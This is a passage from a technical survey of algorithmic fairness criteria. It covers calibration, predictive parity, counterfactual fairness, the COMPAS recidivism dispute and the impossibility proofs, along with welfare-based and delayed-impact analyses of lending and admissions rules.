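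E[M | S = s, A = 1] = E[M | S = s, A = 0]

A judge or employer can then interpret a given score the same way for both groups. Chouldechova notes that educational testers widely accept this standard and describe a test that meets it as free from predictive bias.

Calibration is more demanding than predictive parity in that it applies at every score, not just to the average above a cut-off, but a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose that in both groups, 90 per cent of people with a score of 0.9 and 60 per cent of those with 0.6 are productive, and an employer hires everyone with either score. If 40 people hired from group 0 have a score of 0.9 and 20 have 0.6, 80 per cent of them will be productive. If 10 people hired from group 1 have a score of 0.9 and 50 have 0.6, only 65 per cent will be. If a score has only two values, one for hiring and one for rejection, calibration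 does guarantee predictive parity, and it also requires the rejected people in both groups to have equal average merit.

The names of these criteria cause confusion. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use "balance for the positive class" to mean that people who truly have the predicted trait receive the same average score in each group:

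E[S | M = 1, A = 1] = E[S | M = 1, A = 0]

Kasy uses "balance" to mean predictive parity. If the certificate counts as a score of 1 and its absence as 0, the hiring example satisfies balance as Kleinberg and colleagues define it, with averages of 0.8 in both groups, but fails it as Kasy defines it, with averages of 0.8 and 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues also define calibration more strictly, so that a score of 0.6 must mean that 60 per cent of the people who receive it have the trait. Under the formula above, the share could be 40 per cent, as long as it was the same in both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that some researchers use "predictive parity" to mean calibration, and themselves use "predictive equality" to mean equal false positive rates.

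| Criterion | Quantity compared | Group 0 | Group 1 | Met? | Refers to merit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share hired | 0.50 | 0.32 | No (ratio 0.64) | No |
| Conditional statistical parity | Share hired, with and without certificate | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Yes | Through a stand-in |
| Equal opportunity | Share of the productive hired | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of the unproductive hired | 0.20 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
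| Predictive parity | Productive share of those hired | 0.80 | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| Calibration | Productive share, with and without certificate | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 and 0.06 | No | Yes |

The last column uses Kasy's distinction between criteria that refer to merit and those that don't. An employer accused of hiring too few people from group 1 can respond to the criteria that refer to merit by showing that fewer of them are productive, but this is no defence under demographic parity. Individual fairness may or may not refer to merit, depending on how it measures the distance between people. The table's mixture of passes and failures is typical when base rates differ, and Kleinberg et al. and Chouldechova proved that some conflict between criteria is then nearly always unavoidable.

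### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, wanted to know whether a person would have received the same decision as a member of another group. Let W(a′) be the decision that someone in group a would have received if they had belonged to group a′. A yes-or-no decision is *counterfactually fair* if

P(W(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(W(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

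Changing a person's group may also change their other features. If race affects which school someone attends, the comparison has to allow for a different school. Researchers therefore need a causal model, a set of equations that specify which variables affect which others. They use what they know about a person to infer unobserved background factors, change the person's group in the model, and recalculate everything that depends on the group.

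Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other drivers. Suppose a driver's preference for red, X, equals the driver's aggression, U, plus 1 if the driver belongs to that race. A driver of that race with X = 3 has U = 2, and would have X = 2 if they were of another race. An insurer that sets prices by X and ignores race, as fairness through unawareness requires, unfairly charges this driver extra because of their race. An insurer that takes race into account can subtract the 1 and charge for aggression alone.

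Any prediction that uses only factors unaffected by group membership is counterfactually fair, but a perfectly accurate prediction may not be. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away qualified members of a group, who then default on loans because they have no work. A lender that predicted perfectly who would default would satisfy equalised odds but not counterfactual fairness, since some of those borrowers would have repaid as members of the other group. The lender could object that it did not cause the prejudice and would still lose money on the loans.

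Kusner and colleagues' method makes predictions that are statistically independent of the group, so they also come close to demographic parity. Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are the same criterion. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim in an earlier paper's title that they basically are.

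Other researchers thought the criterion excluded too much. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, describe a more flexible version, *path-specific fairness*, in which race may affect a decision by some routes but not others. A college might allow race to affect admission through how well schools prepared applicants, but not through access to admission-test coaching. They also describe criteria that consider what would happen if the decision, rather than the person's race, were different. One of these requires that, among applicants who would graduate if admitted, a college admit the same share of each group.

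Nilforoshan and colleagues then proved that if a college's admissions policy satisfies such definitions, there is almost always another policy that would produce both more graduates and a more diverse class. To satisfy one prominent definition, the college would have to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications.

### The dispute over race as a cause

A more basic objection is that nobody can, even in principle, change a person's race while leaving everything else about the world as it was. Causal models assume *modularity*, that one link in the model can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this assumption is false for race and sex, because many of their supposed effects are part of what these categories are.

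They use religion as an example, treating Mass as part of Catholicism rather than an effect of a separate trait of being Catholic. A researcher can easily describe a Catholic who never goes to Mass and see how an employer responds. But if no Catholic went to Mass or believed in the resurrection, Catholicism would be a different religion, and nobody could assume that belonging to it had the same effects as it does now.

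Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A causal analyst would separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the perception of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means in this society. Asking how Berkeley would treat women if they applied to mathematics as often as men may therefore reveal little about whether it actually discriminates.

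Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong because of the social meanings attached to sex. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but earlobes do not affect a person's standing in society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to describe what makes up a category before debating which ways of acting on it are wrong. This would make the moral debate clearer, but it would not give auditors a rate to calculate.

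Experiments can test something narrower. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés to which they had randomly assigned typically Black or White names. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, report that the White names received 50 per cent more callbacks, and that a better résumé helped applicants with White names more. If W(a, x′) is the decision about an application with a name that suggests group a and other contents x′, the criterion is

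E[W(1, X′) − W(0, X′) | X′ = x′] = 0

This comparison shows whether employers respond to a signal of race. It does not measure any effect of race on what applicants could put on their résumés. An algorithm that never reads names would pass this test even if it used neighbourhood as a substitute for race.

The moment when a decision-maker perceives someone's race also affects which factors a study of discrimination can adjust for. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) explains that a study of prosecutors can adjust for the contents of the police report, because the report exists before the prosecutor learns the defendant's race. This holds even if the police were biased, but the result then concerns only discrimination by the prosecutor.

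Several researchers have tried to rescue the broader causal definitions. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses a different kind of counterfactual to avoid assuming modularity. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) compares someone who complains of discrimination with people who have the features the complainant would have had in the other group, rather than the complainant's actual features.

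Mossé and colleagues treat race as a higher-level description of many specific facts, just as "red" is a higher-level description of crimson and scarlet. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one because it is red, even though every red thing has some particular shade. Similarly, changing race in a model always means changing some of the facts that make it up, such as a name. The researcher has to specify which ones, so moral disagreements remain, but other people can see and challenge the choice.

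Whether a study finds any discrimination can depend on whether it holds other traits equal across races. Leavitt (2026) shows in *Which Effect of Race?* that a randomised experiment can measure the effect of race either with all other traits held equal or with those traits differing between races as they do in society. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment in which voters judged candidates in a Spanish-language campaign. Hispanic voters showed no preference for Hispanic candidates when other traits were equal, but did prefer them when those traits varied with ethnicity.

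## 2016 to 2018: the COMPAS dispute and the proofs of conflict

The choice between fairness criteria became a public argument in May 2016, when reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, published *Machine Bias*. They claimed that COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that sold it, denied this. Both sides calculated correctly from the same court records, but they used different fairness criteria. Within months, researchers had proved that hardly any score could satisfy both criteria.

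### The scores in Broward County

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire on topics such as past arrests, work, housing and friends' criminal behaviour. None of the questions are about race. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. A person counted as reoffending if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years, the period specified in Northpointe's guide. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count.

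To compare errors, the reporters left out people with less than two years of records, which reduced the sample to 7,214. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

| Defendants | Label | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Higher risk | 1,369 | 805 | 2,174 |
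| Black | Low risk | 532 | 990 | 1,522 |
| White | Higher risk | 505 | 349 | 854 |
| White | Low risk | 461 | 1,139 | 1,600 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black people and 23 per cent of White people had a higher-risk label (the false positive rates). Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of Black people and 48 per cent of White people had a low-risk label (the false negative rates, which equal one minus the true positive rates). The reporters also compared defendants with similar ages, criminal histories and later behaviour, and found that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to receive a higher score.

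### The company's reply

Northpointe instead compared Black and White defendants who had received the same label. Of the defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63 per cent of Black people and 59 per cent of White people reoffended, so the score came close to predictive parity. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, and found that it was calibrated. For example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that among defendants with a score of 7, 61 per cent of Black people and 60 per cent of White people reoffended.

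The two sides divided the same errors by different totals. COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to 805 Black and 349 White defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica divided these numbers by all the defendants in each group who did not reoffend, which gives 45 and 23 per cent. Testing for predictive parity means dividing them by all the defendants in each group who received the label, which gives 37 and 41 per cent. COMPAS appears to have treated Black defendants much worse by the first calculation and White defendants slightly worse by the second.

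ProPublica answered that Northpointe had taken the perspective of its customers, mainly judges. A judge knows a defendant's score but not what the defendant will do, and so wants the score to mean the same thing for everyone. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being wrongly labelled higher risk. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused them in the same reply by describing the 45 per cent as a share of higher-risk Black defendants.

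Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the disparity grew when it counted only high scores. The false positive rates were then 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for White defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing error that left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's sample. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and changes the predictive values. ProPublica's main finding still holds because the error rates hardly change, since each is calculated among reoffenders alone or non-reoffenders alone.

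A new arrest is also an imperfect record of a new crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when American police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the measured base rates, error rates and predictive values could all be misleading.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that arithmetic links the two sides' measures. Let p be a group's base rate, and let TPR and FPR be its true and false positive rates. Predictive parity compares groups by *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of labelled people who reoffend.

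Correctly labelled people make up p × TPR of the group, and wrongly labelled people make up (1 − p) × FPR. The predictive value is therefore

PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Rearranging this gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The first factor is the number of reoffenders for each non-reoffender, and the second is the number of wrong labels for each correct one. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

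In the hiring example, the base rates are 0.5 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1. Suppose the employer now wants a predictive value of 0.8 in both groups while keeping both true positive rates at 0.8. The false positive rates must then be

Group 0: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.2

Group 1: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

In group 1, the employer would still hire 16 productive people, but only 4 unproductive ones instead of 16. An unproductive applicant from group 0 would then be four times as likely to be hired as one from group 1.

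In Broward County, 51 per cent of the Black defendants in the sample and 39 per cent of the White ones reoffended. If COMPAS had identified the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its higher-risk label had been equally reliable for both, the difference in base rates alone would have produced a false positive rate of 38 per cent for Black defendants, compared with 23 per cent for White ones. Northpointe was therefore right that much of the gap follows from the base rates. The actual false positive rate for Black defendants was 45 per cent, mainly because COMPAS labelled a larger share of Black reoffenders as higher risk.

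The identity also shows a mistake in ProPublica's technical reply. ProPublica calculated the ratio of TPR to FPR, which was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White ones, and inferred that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. But that chance also depends on the base rate, and ProPublica's own table gives it as 59 per cent for White defendants and 63 per cent for Black ones.

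When base rates differ between groups, an institution has to let at least one of predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate differ too. Chouldechova calculated that if the label had the same predictive value for both groups and Black defendants' false positive rate fell to the White level, their false negative rate would rise from 28 to about 70 per cent. The label would then miss most Black reoffenders. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. Even a small difference in predictive value permits a much wider range of error rates.

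Unequal error rates matter if courts punish people more severely because of a higher-risk label. If the label added 12 months to a sentence, then at the Broward error rates, Black defendants who did not reoffend would receive sentences about 2.6 months longer, on average, than White defendants who did not reoffend. Among reoffenders, the difference would be about 2.4 months. Chouldechova applied two hypothetical sentencing rules, based on Pennsylvania's guidelines, to the Broward defendants. Average sentences were longer for Black defendants among both reoffenders and non-reoffenders, except on the most serious charges, where there were few cases. The gap in false positive rates also persisted among people with few or no earlier offences.

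### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for probability scores. They considered three conditions: calibration in their strict sense, equal average scores across groups for reoffenders, and equal average scores across groups for non-reoffenders. A score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

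The main step of the proof is short. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who do not. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend. For example, 100 people with a score of 0.6 have a total score of 60, and 60 of them reoffend. Dividing by the size of the group gives

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

With a base rate of 0.5 this becomes x = 1 − y, and with a base rate of 0.2 it becomes x = (1 − y)/4. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations must hold, so y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone who will reoffend then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

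If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and imperfect scores can satisfy them. The simplest solution gives everyone the base rate as their score, which satisfies all three conditions, but a judge cannot use it to tell individuals apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The theorem applies to human judgement too, so a court would face the same limits without the algorithm.

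Kasy gives a simplified proof for yes-or-no decisions. It requires the two groups to have equal true and false positive rates, and equal average merit both among the people hired and among those rejected. In the hiring example, the shares of group 0 in each category are as follows.

| Group 0 | Hired | Not hired |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Unproductive | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose a table for group 1 meets all the conditions, and let q be the share of the group who are productive and hired. Average merit among those hired must match group 0, so the share who are unproductive and hired is q/4. The true positive rate must also match, so the share who are productive but rejected is q/4. Average merit among those rejected must match too, so the share who are unproductive and rejected is four times the share who are productive but rejected, or q. The four shares add up to 2.5q, which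 must equal 1, so q is 0.4. The table for group 1 is therefore identical to the one for group 0, and the groups have the same base rate.

The argument holds only if at least three of the four cells contain someone. Perfect prediction is the exception because the employer hires exactly the productive applicants, which leaves two cells empty. No ratio then connects the other two, so the base rates can differ.

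The condition on rejected applicants rules out cases where PPV, TPR and FPR are equal across groups even though base rates differ. For example, an employer that hired half of the productive applicants in each group, and nobody else, would have the same three values in both, but the average merit of rejected applicants would differ between the groups.

### The cost of the constraints in Broward County

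The proofs establish that the criteria conflict, but not how much an institution gives up by satisfying one of them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this loss for 3,377 Black and White defendants from the Broward data. They built their own model, which left out race, to predict each defendant's risk of committing a violent crime within two years, and imagined a court that detains 30 per cent of defendants. They compared a policy of detaining the riskiest 30 per cent, whatever their race, with the best policy under each of three fairness constraints.

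| Constraint | Detainees who would go free without it | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Of 1,000 defendants, the court would detain 300. Under demographic parity, 51 of those 300 would be people it would otherwise have released, and 51 riskier defendants would go free in their place.

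Ignoring the constraints also has a drawback. A single risk threshold would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of White defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of White defendants. Such gaps could remain even if base rates were equal. When two groups have the same average risk but risks are more spread out in one, a larger share of that group may be above the threshold.

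These estimates depend on how Corbett-Davies and colleagues set up the problem. They hold the number of detainees fixed, treat all violent crimes as equally harmful and assume that a day in jail does the same harm to whoever serves it. They also leave out long-term effects, such as how detention affects a defendant's later life. They note that a court could supervise people outside jail, or that released defendants could receive services that make reoffending less likely. Either policy might reduce crime without requiring the court to swap one detainee for another.

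### Whether the conflict is a moral dilemma

Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that, outside the two exceptions, people can reasonably criticise any set of risk scores as biased, and they did not recommend a criterion. Many researchers have taken this to mean that institutions have to choose between real values. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, connect these values to people's own interests. If people know how they will behave and their preferences do not depend on their group, error rates must be equal for nobody to want to switch groups before the decision. In Broward County, a Black defendant who was not going to reoffend would have had a reason to switch, because it would have cut the chance of a higher-risk label from 45 to 23 per cent. Predictive parity corresponds to a comparison after the decision, when two people with the same label should look equally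 risky whatever their group.

How much each interest matters can depend on what the label leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the view that more false positives among Black defendants are unfair if they lead to jail, but not if they lead to access to useful services.

The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the dilemma in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He argues that if a plainly fair prediction can violate a criterion, then fairness does not require that criterion. In his example, people receive coins at random, each marked with its true chance of landing heads, and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The best way to predict whose coins will land heads is to use the mark as the score and predict heads whenever it is above 0.5.

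Room A has 12 coins marked 0.75 and 8 marked 0.125. Room B has 10 marked 0.6 and 10 marked 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as marked, ten people in each room get heads. The base rates are therefore equal, but the results still differ.

| Quantity | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
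| Positive predictive value | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The coins in room A are easier to predict because their chances of landing heads are further from one half, but no one is treated unfairly because of their room. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, the method violates all except calibration. The violated criteria include predictive parity, on which Northpointe relied, and the equal error rates that ProPublica looked for.

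Hedden limits the conclusion to predictions. A court could use a fair prediction unfairly, and Hedden allows that it might be right to set different bail thresholds for different groups or to deal with the inequality through other policies. Violating one of the other criteria can also be evidence that something is wrong.

Critics doubt that the example applies to real groups. Nobody assigns people to races at random, and race affects the arrests, jobs and addresses that an algorithm uses. A reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that Hedden's reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems today, and that the rejected criteria might be necessary for some of them. The philosopher Lily Hu questions calibration itself. Unless its predictions are perfect, a score cannot be calibrated for every possible way of dividing people into groups, so it cannot mean the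 same thing whatever group a person belongs to.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also show that calibrated scores can be used to discriminate deliberately. Suppose 20 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of White defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose risk score is above 30 per cent. An official who wants to free every White defendant uses criminal records to give Black defendants scores of 10, 20 or 40 per cent, but ignores White defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black people. Comparing false positive rates would reveal the difference. Hedden could reply that calibration is necessary for fairness but not sufficient, in which case error rates would still be useful as a warning.

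According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman asked in 2020 whether a decision-maker weighs false positives and false negatives in the same way for each group. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants, but only about half the false negative rate for White defendants. This could mean that the system treated wrongly detaining a White person as a worse mistake than wrongly detaining a Black person. But Hellman considers the difference only suggestive, because unequal base rates also affect the ratio.

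Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* against using equal false positive rates to measure fairness, and says decision-makers should instead give equal weight to the harm that errors do to each group. If wrongly setting high bail hurts poor defendants more, for example, a court should require stronger evidence of risk before imposing it on them. This could justify different thresholds even when the score is calibrated, but the court would need to know how much harm its mistakes cause.

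Kasy thinks researchers have read too much into the proofs. Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can satisfy a certain set of reasonable conditions, and some people concluded that democracy was impossible. Kasy considers it equally misguided to conclude that fairness is impossible. In Kasy's view, equal error rates and predictive parity imperfectly approximate the same goal, a decision that matches merit. When a decision-maker makes almost no errors in any group, the error rates are all close to zero and therefore close to each other. Kasy also derives a bound that links violations of the criteria to lost profit.

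The approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues supports Kasy's point about the limit of perfect prediction, but COMPAS was far from that limit. Its label was correct for 65 per cent of the defendants in ProPublica's sample, so a court that used it still had to decide which errors to accept and who would bear them. Even perfect prediction would have left the groups' treatment unequal, because it would have given the higher-risk label to 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the White ones.

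## From 2018: economists judge algorithms by social welfare

Proofs that fairness criteria conflict leave open which errors a court should accept. From 2018, a group of economists and computer scientists proposed that whoever is responsible for the decisions should first state whose welfare counts and how much, then look for the rule that produces the most welfare. This approach treats fairness as a preference about results, whereas computer scientists had usually imposed it as a constraint on the algorithm.

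Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) stated the main conclusion in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a short paper on college admissions. A preference for fairness may change how a college uses its predictions, for example by giving it a reason to set different thresholds for different groups, but it should not change how the college makes them. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*.

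### Predict first, then apply the weights

Rambachan and colleagues imagine a *social planner*, the economists' term for a decision-maker who wants what is best for society. The planner can treat at most a share C of the applicants, and gives each group a welfare weight ψ. In the notation of the hiring model, the planner wants to make

E[ψ(A)·M·W]

as large as possible while keeping E[W] at or below C. Because the planner cannot see merit, predicted merit m(x, a) has to take its place. The planner ranks applicants by ψ(a)·m(x, a) and fills the places from the top. If the places run out when weighted merit falls to λ, the rule is to admit anyone for whom

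m(x, a) > λ/ψ(a)

A group with a larger weight therefore has a lower threshold. If λ is 0.6, a weight of 1 gives a threshold of 0.6 and a weight of 1.5 gives a threshold of 0.4.

Suppose a college has 90 places and defines merit as graduating. A weight of 1.5 for group 1 means the planner values two graduates from that group as much as three from group 0. The table leaves out applicants whose chance of graduating is below 0.4, because the college rejects them with or without the weights.

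| Applicants | Chance of graduating | Weighted merit | Admitted without weights | Admitted with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from group 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 from group 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| 20 from group 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 from group 1 | 0.45 | 0.675 | No | Yes |

Applying the weights moves 30 places from group 0 to group 1. The expected number of graduates falls from 64.5 to 61.5, a loss that anyone who disagrees with the weights can see. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also derived group-specific thresholds, but as a way for a court to satisfy a fairness constraint while giving up as little as possible of its other goals. Here the thresholds follow from the weights, and no rate has to be equal between the groups. This leaves open whether the law would allow them.

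The weights appear only in the last step. Rambachan and colleagues call this *equity irrelevance*. However much the planner cares about equality, the best prediction is the most accurate one, and it should use every available feature, including group membership. Hiding group membership from the model can harm the people this is meant to protect. Suppose applicants with good school grades but poor test scores have a 70 per cent chance of graduating in group 1 and a 40 per cent chance in group 0. For applicants with good test scores but poor grades, the chances are 40 per cent in group 1 and 70 per cent in group 0. If four fifths of each type of applicant belong to group 0, a model that ignores group membership will predict 46 per cent for those with good grades and 64 per cent for those with good test scores. It will then rank group 1's applicants in the wrong order. Lowering the threshold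 for group 1 cannot fix this, because the college would still admit the group's weaker applicants before its stronger ones.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues found this problem in real data. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes how they used a survey of American students to predict who would get low grades at college. They compared a model that ignored race, one that used it, and one that adjusted grades and test scores until Black and White applicants had the same averages. The model that ignored race misranked Black applicants. Including race could produce a class that was both stronger and more diverse.

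Equity irrelevance also holds when the records are biased. An employer may have no record of productivity, only performance reviews by supervisors who mark one group down. Rambachan and colleagues show that the planner should still use the reviews if they contain any information about productivity. The planner predicts the reviews as accurately as possible, then corrects the predictions using beliefs about how reviews relate to productivity. The hiring decisions depend heavily on those beliefs, and the planner cannot check them by collecting more reviews, because productivity never appears in the records. Two planners with the same weights and the same data could hire different people because they disagree about how biased the supervisors are.

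### Three sources of a gap

When an algorithm predicts lower merit for one group, the remedy depends on the reason. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, split the difference between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

gap in predictions = gap in base rates + gap in measurement error + gap in estimation error

Measurement error is the difference between the recorded trait and the one the decision-maker cares about. Estimation error is the difference between the algorithm's prediction and the recorded trait.

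For example, an algorithm might predict that 60 per cent of male applicants and 45 per cent of female applicants would perform well. Suppose the figure for men is correct, but 55 per cent of the women would perform well. Supervisors would give good reviews to only 47 per cent of the women, and the algorithm, trained on data from few women, underestimates even that. Of the 15-percentage-point gap, 5 points then come from base rates, 8 from biased reviews and 2 from poor estimation. More data on women could remove the 2 points, and a better measure of performance could remove the 8. The other 5 come from conditions outside the firm, and changing those may require policies that take effect long before anyone applies for the job.

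Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found a case of measurement error in American health data. They trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes, then compared its predictions with a measure that also included blood tests. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may have less access to doctors. This happened even though the model used race and ethnicity as features, so giving a model all the available information does not correct a badly chosen target.

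In *Algorithmic Fairness: A Tale of Two Approaches*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) uses the split to argue against fairness constraints, which he says try to remove the whole gap even though better algorithms can remove only the part caused by errors. This objection applies to demographic parity, which would equalise the hiring rates in the example whatever the cause of the gap. It applies less to equal opportunity, which lets hiring rates differ when base rates do. The split is also hard to calculate, because separating base rates from measurement error requires information about merit that the records lack.

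### What a loan does to the borrower

Judging a rule by its results requires predicting how it will affect people. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether fairness criteria help the disadvantaged group. In their model, a bank lends once, and borrowers' credit scores then rise if they repay and fall if they default. They measure a group's outcome by the change in its average score.

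Suppose the bank earns £100 when a borrower repays a loan and loses £400 when a borrower defaults, so it breaks even if the chance of repayment is 80 per cent. Repaying raises the borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100, so a loan raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 20 have a 75 per cent chance and 60 have a 40 per cent chance. If the bank lends to the safest borrowers first, the group's average score changes as follows.

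| Share of the group that gets a loan | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +7.0 |
| 40% | +9.5 |
| 60% | +1.5 |
| 70% | −2.5 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the *outcome curve*. It rises while new borrowers are likely to repay and falls once they are likely to default. A profit-maximising bank would stop at 20 per cent, where the group gains less than it could. At 60 per cent the group still gains, but less than it would from the profit-maximising bank, which they call relative harm. At 70 per cent the loans leave the group with a lower average score than no loans would, which they call active harm.

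Demographic parity can push the bank that far. If the bank would otherwise lend to 70 per cent of the other group, it now has to choose one rate for both. When the disadvantaged group is small, the bank loses less by making bad loans to a few of its members than by refusing many good customers in the larger group, so it sets the common rate close to 70 per cent. Equal opportunity can cause harm in the same way. It can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it were only maximizing profit. This happens if the bank already approves a larger share of that group's reliable borrowers than of the other group's, which is possible when the disadvantaged group is very unequal.

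Liu and colleagues proved that either criterion can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and that neither criterion is always better than the other. Their experiments with American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory. They also proved that the profit-maximising bank never causes active harm, provided that any loan it expects to profit from also benefits the borrower on average. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that loses the whole loan on a default and earns only interest on a repayment, but it would fail for a lender that makes its money from late fees.

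The case for the criteria is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because it then lends the group too little and a constraint that increases lending is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping the constraint and raising the group's average score directly, subject to a limit on the profit the bank gives up. In the example, the bank would lend to 40 per cent of the group. It would expect to lose £500 in total on the extra 20 loans, half of the £1,000 it expects to make from the 20 safest borrowers.

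The model covers only one round of lending and assumes that being refused a loan does not change anyone's score. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) follows groups until their scores stabilize, also using credit data divided by race. In its simulations, equal opportunity improved both groups' scores. Demographic parity temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both better off. These results depended on the task and on where the groups started, so they do not overturn the finding of Liu and colleagues, but they show that a constraint that looks harmful after one round may not be harmful in the long run.

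### Constraints that leave both groups worse off

Liu and colleagues showed that a constraint can harm the group it should protect, and Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, showed that it can harm both groups. They studied a support vector machine, an algorithm that chooses a boundary between two classes of people, with a penalty for each person on the wrong side or too close to it. According to *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019), they capped the difference between the two groups' welfare and calculated the effect of tightening the cap, which sometimes lowered both groups' welfare.

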